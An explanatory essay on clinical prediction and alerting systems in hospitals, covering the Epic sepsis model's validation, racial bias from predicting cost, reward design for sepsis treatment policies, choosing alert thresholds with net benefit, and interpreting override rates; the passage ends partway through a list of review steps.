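Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

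Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, higher than the Michigan team found. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), team physician Karandeep Singh attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis for the model. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

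A warning system that predicts recognized sepsis can give a lower score to the patient who needs the alarm more. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, but doctors would recognize it only half the time because her symptoms are unusual. Another has a 20% chance and typical symptoms, which doctors would recognize 90% of the time. A perfect model of recognized sepsis would give the first patient 15% and the second 18%, even though the first is more likely to have sepsis and much more likely to have sepsis that doctors would miss without an alarm.

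One likely reason the model performed poorly, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses these orders can look accurate without giving doctors any new information.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The Michigan team had used the same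 183 patients, only 7% of the sepsis cases, to show how little the model added.

Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that he asked people not to go around "dunking" on the company. The Michigan definition, like Epic's, did not measure illness alone. It combined the CDC's surveillance criteria, which depend on doctors having given antibiotics, with diagnosis codes that counted only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

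Later evidence suggests that the definition explains some but not all of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues at another institution, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first model. But when Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3 at four health systems, the first model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the hospital also matters a great deal. Timing can matter as much. In a study by Kamran and colleagues, also cited by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

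Version 2, released in 2022, changed the target from billing codes to Sepsis-3. Epic also replaced the original regression formula, which had the same coefficients everywhere, with a set of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began this work in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022), four months before the Michigan paper came out. The paper's publication therefore can't have started the redesign, although it may have influenced it. The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

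Singh's objection still applies to the new target in a weaker form. A patient meets Sepsis-3 only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis that doctors never treated. An alert can also make itself look correct by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably at the four systems after they switched models, which suggests that this effect was small, but all four had already been using alerts from the old model. Physician chart review is the accepted standard for deciding who had sepsis, and a hospital could do it for a sample of patients, including some whom nobody treated for sepsis.

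The team that exposed the billing-code target included physicians, two nurses and an engineer. Singh, one of the physicians, held posts in internal medicine and learning health sciences. Their clinical knowledge gave them reason to suspect the target, because they knew that doctors miss sepsis and that billing is unreliable. They could confirm the suspicion only because they also had the model's scores for their own patients.

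### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

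The algorithm was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted their total medical spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, spending in that year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and a fairness test comparing predicted with actual spending would have shown little disparity.

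The racial gap appeared when the researchers compared patients' illnesses. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, when an accurate prediction of spending is used to measure need, patients who receive too little care appear to need less of it.

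"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients equally, but the simulation relies on how ill patients turned out to be during the year, which no model could know in advance.

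The other estimate comes from changing the target. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict total cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the health model. This improvement came with somewhat worse predictions of spending, as the patients chosen by the health model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the cost model.

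Whether that loss matters depends on what the program is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because the program aims partly to save money and others in the industry use the same target. But they argue that such programs mainly prevent medical crises and increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care. A hospital that still wanted a financial target could predict only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

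The primary care doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors knew their patients, but each saw only a few scores, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of people. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that some of the doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of past treatment.

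The researchers who found the problem worked in emergency medicine, general medicine, public health, health policy and economics. The crucial fact, that Black patients receive less care for the same level of need, had been known for at least two decades. The researchers were unusual in having access to the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health all at once. This case therefore supports bringing in people who know how a health system treats different patients, but it is weaker evidence for hiring informaticists in particular. A clinician with technical skills who could not see the target would have been no more able to find the problem than the primary care doctors were.

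### Writing the reward for a treatment policy

Some systems recommend treatments instead of predicting an outcome. Their developers often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward over time. For a patient in intensive care, the state is the latest vital signs and test results, the action is a treatment decision, and the reward is a number assigned to what happens next. Hospital records don't include rewards, so the developers have to define them. The software learns a policy, which is a rule that recommends an action for every state.

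Developers could give a model 100 points if the patient survives and take away 100 if the patient dies. This reward is close to what people care about, but it comes only once per patient and gives little indication of which of the many earlier decisions helped. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, such as for improved blood pressure. Each addition makes learning easier but introduces another proxy, and somebody has to decide how much weight it gets relative to survival.

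The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe their project as bridging intensive care and machine learning, "two very different academic communities". Despite the team's mixed expertise, the system drew criticism, including a paper titled *Does the "artificial intelligence clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which built a visual tool around the system, raises the possibility of bias in how the AI Clinician's evaluation weighted patients' outcomes.

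The weighting problem arises because researchers can't let an untested policy treat patients. They use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how the policy would have done from the records of patients whose doctors happened to act as it would have recommended. In one common version, each patient's outcome gets a weight. Every decision multiplies that weight by the probability that the policy would choose the doctor's action, divided by the probability that doctors choose it for such patients. If the policy recommends only one action at each decision, a single disagreement reduces the weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time and make one decision an hour. After 24 hours, only about 8% of patients (0.9^24) would still count, and the estimate would depend heavily on who those patients were.

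Finding this weakness takes statistical training more than clinical experience. Clinicians can contribute by reviewing the sequence of treatments a policy recommends for individual patients, and *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes a method for building this review into the repeated redesign of such systems.

A more recent study shows how much can depend on the reward. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Both drugs raise dangerously low blood pressure, and guidelines suggest vasopressin as the second choice. The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. Each hour, the policy recommended whether to start vasopressin. Its reward was a weighted sum of terms for death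 in the hospital, blood pressure, the SOFA score, lactate (a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and the norepinephrine dose.

The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The policy earned a higher estimated reward than the doctors did, but the researchers had written that reward themselves, so the comparison can't show whether it was a good one. Their analysis of deaths is more informative. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of dying in the hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

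The researchers then changed the reward. When they gave all five parts equal weight, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. They also changed the discount factor, a number usually written γ that reduces the value of later rewards:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and one step per hour, a reward five days away keeps about 30% of its value. At 0.95 it keeps about 0.2%, so the policy learns almost entirely from the next day or two. That change moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11), which is compatible with no benefit. The discount factor determines how much a death on the fifth day counts relative to a better blood pressure this afternoon, even though it looks like a technical setting.

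The norepinephrine part of the reward is especially suspect. Vasopressin reduces the amount of norepinephrine a patient needs. If the reward rises as the norepinephrine dose falls, as the researchers presumably intended, a policy can increase its reward by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin, whether or not the patient gets better. An intensive care doctor would have the knowledge to spot this before training began. The published results do not show how much this effect contributed to the 87% figure.

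Clinical knowledge also helps check the mortality result from outside the study. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting such studies, compares the result with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The guide advises caution because the apparent benefit of following the policy is larger than those trials would lead doctors to expect, though the timing of the drug might explain some of the difference. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside, since doctors who acted as it recommended may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

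A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is now testing part of the idea. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, the hospitals alternate between an earlier and a later strategy for starting vasopressin. The earlier strategy starts it when the other drugs reach a quarter of the dose that the later strategy requires. The trial will not test the learned policy itself, but it can show whether starting earlier saves lives. Its main outcome is death from any cause within 28 days, so nobody has to decide how many points a lower lactate is worth.

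## Deciding when an alert should fire

Once a model has a target, it can score every patient, but somebody still has to choose the score at which the software interrupts a nurse. Lowering this threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Accuracy figures show how many of each to expect at a given threshold, but not which threshold is best, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless evaluation. Choosing a threshold is therefore a value judgment, even if the person choosing it considers it a technical decision.

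### The rule for acting

Doctors had a theory of thresholds nearly four decades before Epic released its first sepsis model. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Between the two, a physician should order a test, and above the higher one, the physician should treat without testing.

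An alert needs only one. Suppose that acting on a patient who has the condition does an amount of good B, compared with not acting, and that acting on a patient who doesn't have it does an amount of harm H. If the patient's risk is p, acting gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the cost whenever p is above

pₜ = H ÷ (H + B)

If a needed evaluation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold pₜ is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Clinicians who set it there accept up to nine needless evaluations for each needed one.

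The threshold also depends on what happens after the alert. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert that asks a nurse to recheck vital signs should fire at a lower risk than one that prompts a doctor to start antibiotics.

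Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, assign values to H and B for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They measured harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. That figure is 5% when surgeons operate needlessly on a benign tumor, 95% when a cancer is missed and 15% when it is treated. H is therefore 5, B is 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

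In their data, a threshold of 31% produced the fewest errors, but choosing it would treat a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation. Among 1,000 such patients, about 410 would have cancer. Lowering the threshold from 31% to 6% would find about 41 more of those cancers and lead to about 142 more needless operations. That is between three and four needless operations for each additional cancer found, while the relative harm of the two errors would justify up to 16.

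### Net benefit

The same trade-off gives a way to score a whole alert system:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the condition, and FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who don't. The last fraction converts false alarms into the same units as cases caught, which Vickers and colleagues compare to an exchange rate. At a pₜ of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one caught case. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

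People disagree about pₜ, so researchers usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. The plot includes two alternatives to the model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody (which always has a net benefit of zero). A model is worth using if it beats both across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose.

AUROC can't replace this calculation. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

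### The second Epic model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation of Epic's second sepsis model provides enough figures to work through a real case. It covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Of these encounters, 7,401 (3.3%) met the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the model by August 2025.

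The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system. The table shows their results at those thresholds, scaled to 1,000 encounters, with each flagged encounter counted once. Net benefit is in cases per 1,000 encounters.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
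| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Cases caught | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Net benefit at pₜ = 10% | 6 | 26 | 15 | 6 |
| Net benefit at pₜ = 15% | −4 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

Per 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the 41 patients with sepsis, or about 25. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it did not flag, was 83%, so it also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163. If clinicians accept nine needless evaluations per case caught, the false alerts cancel out 163 ÷ 9, or about 18 cases, and the net benefit is between 6 and 7 cases per 1,000 encounters. If they accept only between five and six (a pₜ of 15%), the false alerts cancel out about 29 cases and the alert does more harm than good. An alert always breaks even when pₜ equals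 its PPV, which is 13% here.

MetroHealth had fewer cases to find but far fewer false alerts, and its net benefit is positive at both values. Its figures give a PPV of about 22% rather than the published 20% because of rounding. A specificity reported as 96% could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, which puts the number of false alerts between about 34 and 44.

At a pₜ of 10%, the alert is about as useful at Michigan, where its AUROC is 0.82, as at MetroHealth, where it is 0.92. Michigan has more than twice as much sepsis, which makes up for the alert's weaker ranking of patients there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the ranking is weaker partly because sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Only 39% of Michigan's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth.

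A positive net benefit means only that the alert is better than no alert. Patients who barely reach the cutoff score of 14 are presumably less likely to have sepsis than the average flagged patient, whose risk is 13%. If their risk is below 10%, a higher cutoff would be better even for clinicians who accept nine needless evaluations for each case of sepsis found. Anyone willing to accept more than about 49 would do better to evaluate every patient.

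Michigan's 41 cases also exclude many patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition in that hour, before they had a blood count. If these patients are included, the alert caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%. Changing the threshold would not help them, but getting blood counts back faster might.

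The cutoffs ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital can't simply copy another's. The score isn't a probability, and each of the four systems had trained the model on its own records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a score of 25 for initial evaluation. That cutoff would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory.

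### Counting patients or counting scores

The table counts a patient as caught if any score before sepsis began passed the cutoff. But the software computes a new score every 15 minutes, and staff respond to alerts at particular moments. Suppose a patient's score stays above the cutoff for ten hours on Monday and she develops sepsis on Wednesday. The model succeeded if results are counted per patient, but it produced 40 false positives if they are counted per prediction and sepsis must begin within 12 hours.

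The number needed to evaluate is the number of alerts staff must check to find one true case, or 1 ÷ PPV. According to *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, it describes the burden on clinicians, which AUROC doesn't. At the same cutoffs as before, the number needed to evaluate varies greatly with the method of counting.

| Number needed to evaluate | Michigan | MetroHealth |
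|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 8 | 5 |
| Per prediction, sepsis at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 |
| Per prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 21 |
| Per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 43 |

A clinician who agrees to nine needless evaluations per case might have any of these rows in mind, so whoever asks her has to describe the actual work. The Michigan alert meets her standard if she means one check per patient, but falls far short if she means one check every time a score passes the cutoff, with sepsis having to follow within 12 hours for the check to count as useful.

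Tuttle and colleagues compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, using the version of the model that Epic supplies before any local training. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. To measure performance per prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, once an hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They acknowledge that local training would probably help, and cite a locally trained version that reached 0.84 per prediction.

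They argue that counting per patient makes a model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than patients with sepsis, whose records stopped at its onset. A longer record gives the model more chances to produce a high score by luck. When the researchers matched the lengths, the per-patient AUROC rose by 0.08. An informaticist comparing two vendors'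 figures would therefore need to know how each figure was calculated and how long each vendor's patients had stayed.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals usually silence a patient's alert for some hours after it first fires instead of letting it repeat every 15 minutes. When Do and colleagues set their model to catch 80% of the hours that preceded sepsis, they found that it would raise 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis. In a 20-bed unit full of such patients, that would be 264 alarms a day. Silencing repeats for four hours cut the rate to 0.14 an hour per patient, which would still be about 67 alarms a day for the unit.

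Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours at their four health systems. The number of alerts fell substantially, but most of those remaining were still false, because silencing repeats doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't.

Silencing can also hide an alert that matters. Suppose an alert fires at 8 a.m., the nurse finds nothing wrong, and sepsis begins at 5 p.m. If the software blocks further alerts until 4 p.m., the nurse gets an hour's warning at most. When Tuttle and colleagues added eight hours of silencing to their analysis, the AUROC per prediction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis and suppressed the alerts closer to its onset. The result may overstate the harm, because a nurse who has already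 had one alert about a patient may watch that patient more closely. Still, the length of the silencing period needs as much scrutiny as the threshold. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score override the silencing, though this would add some alarms.

### Who supplies the trade-off

Several hospitals have asked clinicians to choose a threshold, usually by asking how much work they could tolerate. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) describes how two Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California did this for a system that predicts deterioration on the ward. A workgroup on "workload and threshold" looked at how the alert's sensitivity would affect clinicians' workload, and before launch the hospitals agreed on a threshold of 8% risk over the next 12 hours. Staff would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which clinicians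 considered acceptable, but the alert's sensitivity at that threshold was only 25%. The usual ways of calling for help stayed in place for patients who did not trigger an alert.

At SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, developers show the clinical team a table of what each alert threshold would produce. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that predicts death so that doctors can offer a palliative care consultation. One threshold gives about 7 alerts a month and finds 39 of 205 patients over ten months. Another gives about 49 alerts a month and finds 154 patients. The second threshold finds 115 more patients but adds 307 false alerts, or fewer than three for each additional patient. A team that chose the first threshold would be deciding that finding those patients was not worth the extra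 work, or that nobody was available to do it.

These two reasons are easy to confuse. A limit on workload is a legitimate part of H, because false alarms take time away from other patients. But if a hospital sets the limit low because it has too few nurses, the threshold reflects its budget as much as anyone's clinical judgment, and it should change when staffing does. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* gives limited staffing as the reason its team favored few false alarms over high sensitivity. The team relied on separate rules, such as one for patients who had received an overdose antidote before arrival, to find people the model missed.

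Asking clinicians how accurate an alert should be doesn't reveal the trade-off either. Most of those surveyed for *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert* wanted at least 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a warning about low blood sugar. If 5% of patients had the problem, an alert that just met both demands would raise about eight false alarms for each true one. If 1% had it, the ratio would be about 42 to one. Probably few of the people who asked for 70% would be happy with both ratios.

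Some researchers have measured a threshold more directly. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* uses an earlier finding that half of primary care clinicians would treat a urinary infection once its probability reached 42.3%. By the formula, the typical clinician thinks a needed treatment does about 1.4 times as much good as a needless one does harm. This threshold is for prescribing, so a hospital couldn't reuse it for an alert that only prompts someone to take a look.

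Patients have the most at stake in the choice of threshold and seem the least likely to be asked about it. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgments about outcomes tend to differ from patients' own, and that the patients' judgments matter more. A doctor can ask a man considering a prostate biopsy what he prefers. Someone with young children may want one at a 5% risk, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait until 15%. A ward alert has to use one threshold for everybody, often including people too ill to discuss it, so patients could influence it only in advance, for example through representatives on the committee that sets it.

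No single group knows enough to set the alert threshold alone. Nurses know how disruptive an interruption is on a busy night, but they also have a stake in the choice because a low threshold would burden them most. Managers decide how many people are available to respond but rarely answer the alerts themselves. The informaticist's job is to frame the question in terms of actual work, convert the answer into a cutoff using the hospital's own data, and show everyone how many cases that cutoff would miss. If nobody asks the question, the threshold will be the vendor's default or whatever the informaticist prefers.

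Even a well-chosen committee would be partly guessing at B, because B depends on how much an alert improves treatment, and the evidence on that is limited. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared two emergency departments before and after they began using an alert. Children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline. Deaths went from 45 of 741 children to 52 of 1,114, a difference that could be due to chance.

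Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the fewest and the most false positives that a sensible person would accept to find one true case, instead of a single figure. Suppose the answers for sepsis run from 5 to 12, which puts pₜ between about 8% and 17%. At MetroHealth, the alert would have a positive net benefit anywhere in that range, so the hospital could turn it on without settling the disagreement. At Michigan, the break-even point of 13% falls inside the range, so the staff would have to settle the disagreement or find a better cutoff.

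## What overrides say about a rule, and how rules are tuned

Once an alert is live, the software records whether clinicians follow its advice or dismiss it. Informaticists use these dismissals, called overrides, to find rules that need tuning, which means changing a live alert's criteria, timing, recipient or format. Override data are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a doctor who dismisses a wrong alert clicks the same button as one who dismisses a correct alert without reading it.

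### Four reasons for an override

The pharmacist could dismiss the warfarin warning from the earlier example for any of four reasons, and each requires a different remedy.

| The alert was | What happened | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A nurse had tested the patient with a bedside meter whose code the rule omits | Correct the rule |
| Right but already handled | The pharmacist had asked for the test, and a nurse was about to draw the blood | Silence the alert once there is an order for the test |
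| Right but badly timed | The pharmacist was dealing with another patient's urgent dose | Move the alert to a quieter moment or a list |
| Right and wrongly ignored | Nobody had tested the patient, and the pharmacist clicked without reading | Make the message clearer, or find out why she was rushing |

Real alerts fail in all these ways. Vanderbilt Health reports that one alert at its medical center was for a heart rehabilitation program that no longer existed, and others reminded staff about flu shots while the patient was under anesthesia. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* found that prescribers at an English hospital were less likely to override an alert about preventing blood clots if it appeared outside ward rounds. The study covered only 119 alerts in one specialty and did not judge whether the overrides were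 correct, but it suggests that timing can matter even when the advice is the same.

Clinicians sometimes ignore correct alerts for reasons that no change to the rule would fix. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that researchers there used machine learning to study dismissed alerts and traced some dismissals to problems with workflow, education or staffing. An overridden alert can also do some good, for instance if a doctor prescribes the drug anyway but watches the patient more closely.

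### Why the override rate misleads

Override rates are high almost everywhere. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73% of medication alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. In an earlier outpatient study led by Nanji, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study*. So roughly a quarter of all alerts in that study ended in an override that reviewers considered inappropriate.

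A lower override rate does not mean clinicians are making better decisions. Doctors overrode only 39% of the alerts from MedGuard, a system that checks outpatient prescriptions, but reviewers judged just 12 of the 545 overrides appropriate. Most of the alerts were apparently correct, so the doctors had few good reasons to dismiss them.

The override rate combines the quality of the rule with the quality of the response:

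override rate = (1 − PPV) × f + PPV × m

Here PPV is the share of alerts that are correct, f is the share of incorrect alerts that clinicians override, and m is the share of correct alerts they override. Clinicians who never made a mistake would override every incorrect alert (f = 1) and no correct ones (m = 0), so their override rate would be 1 − PPV. If an alert recommended treatment and had the same 13% PPV as Michigan's sepsis alert, these clinicians would override it 87% of the time.

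Two rules with the same override rate can therefore have very different problems. In this made-up example, clinicians override every incorrect alert from both rules.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect alerts, all overridden | 880 | 450 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 20 | 450 |
| Correct alerts followed | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of correct alerts followed | 83% | 18% |

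Rule A needs narrower criteria, but its users are responding well. Rule B is right more than half the time, and the hospital needs to find out why clinicians ignore it. To tell the two apart, someone with clinical knowledge has to read patients' charts and judge whether the overrides were appropriate, which takes a lot of time. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers monitor the override rate together with the reasons for overrides, what happens to patients afterwards and which staff receive the most alerts.

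### Testing the idea of alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who have seen too many unimportant alerts pay less attention to all of them. This is plausible, but researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue measurably, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

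Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the main cause, clinicians would override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. In Nanji's outpatient study, the rates varied considerably by type. Drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have been unclear about it. Either way, explaining the danger better might help more than removing other alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet.

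Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore ran something close to a direct test in January 2014, when it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. If the old volume had been wearing doctors out, they should have started paying more attention to the alerts that remained.

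They mostly did not. The share of alerted orders that clinicians cancelled rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Among orders with a single alert, where the researchers could tell which alert people were responding to, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, and acceptance of drug-interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The rise for interaction alerts could have happened without any change in behavior, because the hospital had removed the ones that doctors presumably had the least reason to accept.

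The acceptance rate rose, but the number of orders that clinicians cancelled after an alert fell from 3,249 to 2,884. How much this mattered depends on how many of the lost cancellations would have protected a patient, and the researchers collected data on orders and alerts but not on harm from interactions. Five months may also be too short for doctors to lose the habit of clicking through alerts. The results still suggest that removing a large group of alerts does little by itself to make doctors heed the rest.

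### Clickbusters

Other hospitals have reviewed their alerts one at a time. In 2020, Vanderbilt ran a program called Clickbusters, which recruited physician builders and other interested staff to choose alerts and try to improve them. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe its ten steps:

1. Read the alert's logic and find out when and why it fires.
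2. Check how often it fires and how often people accept it, by department, specialty and role.
3. Look up its history, including the reasons for earlier design decisions.
4. See it as users do, by reviewing a random sample of firings, reading override comments and emailing the people who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence and consult local experts.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
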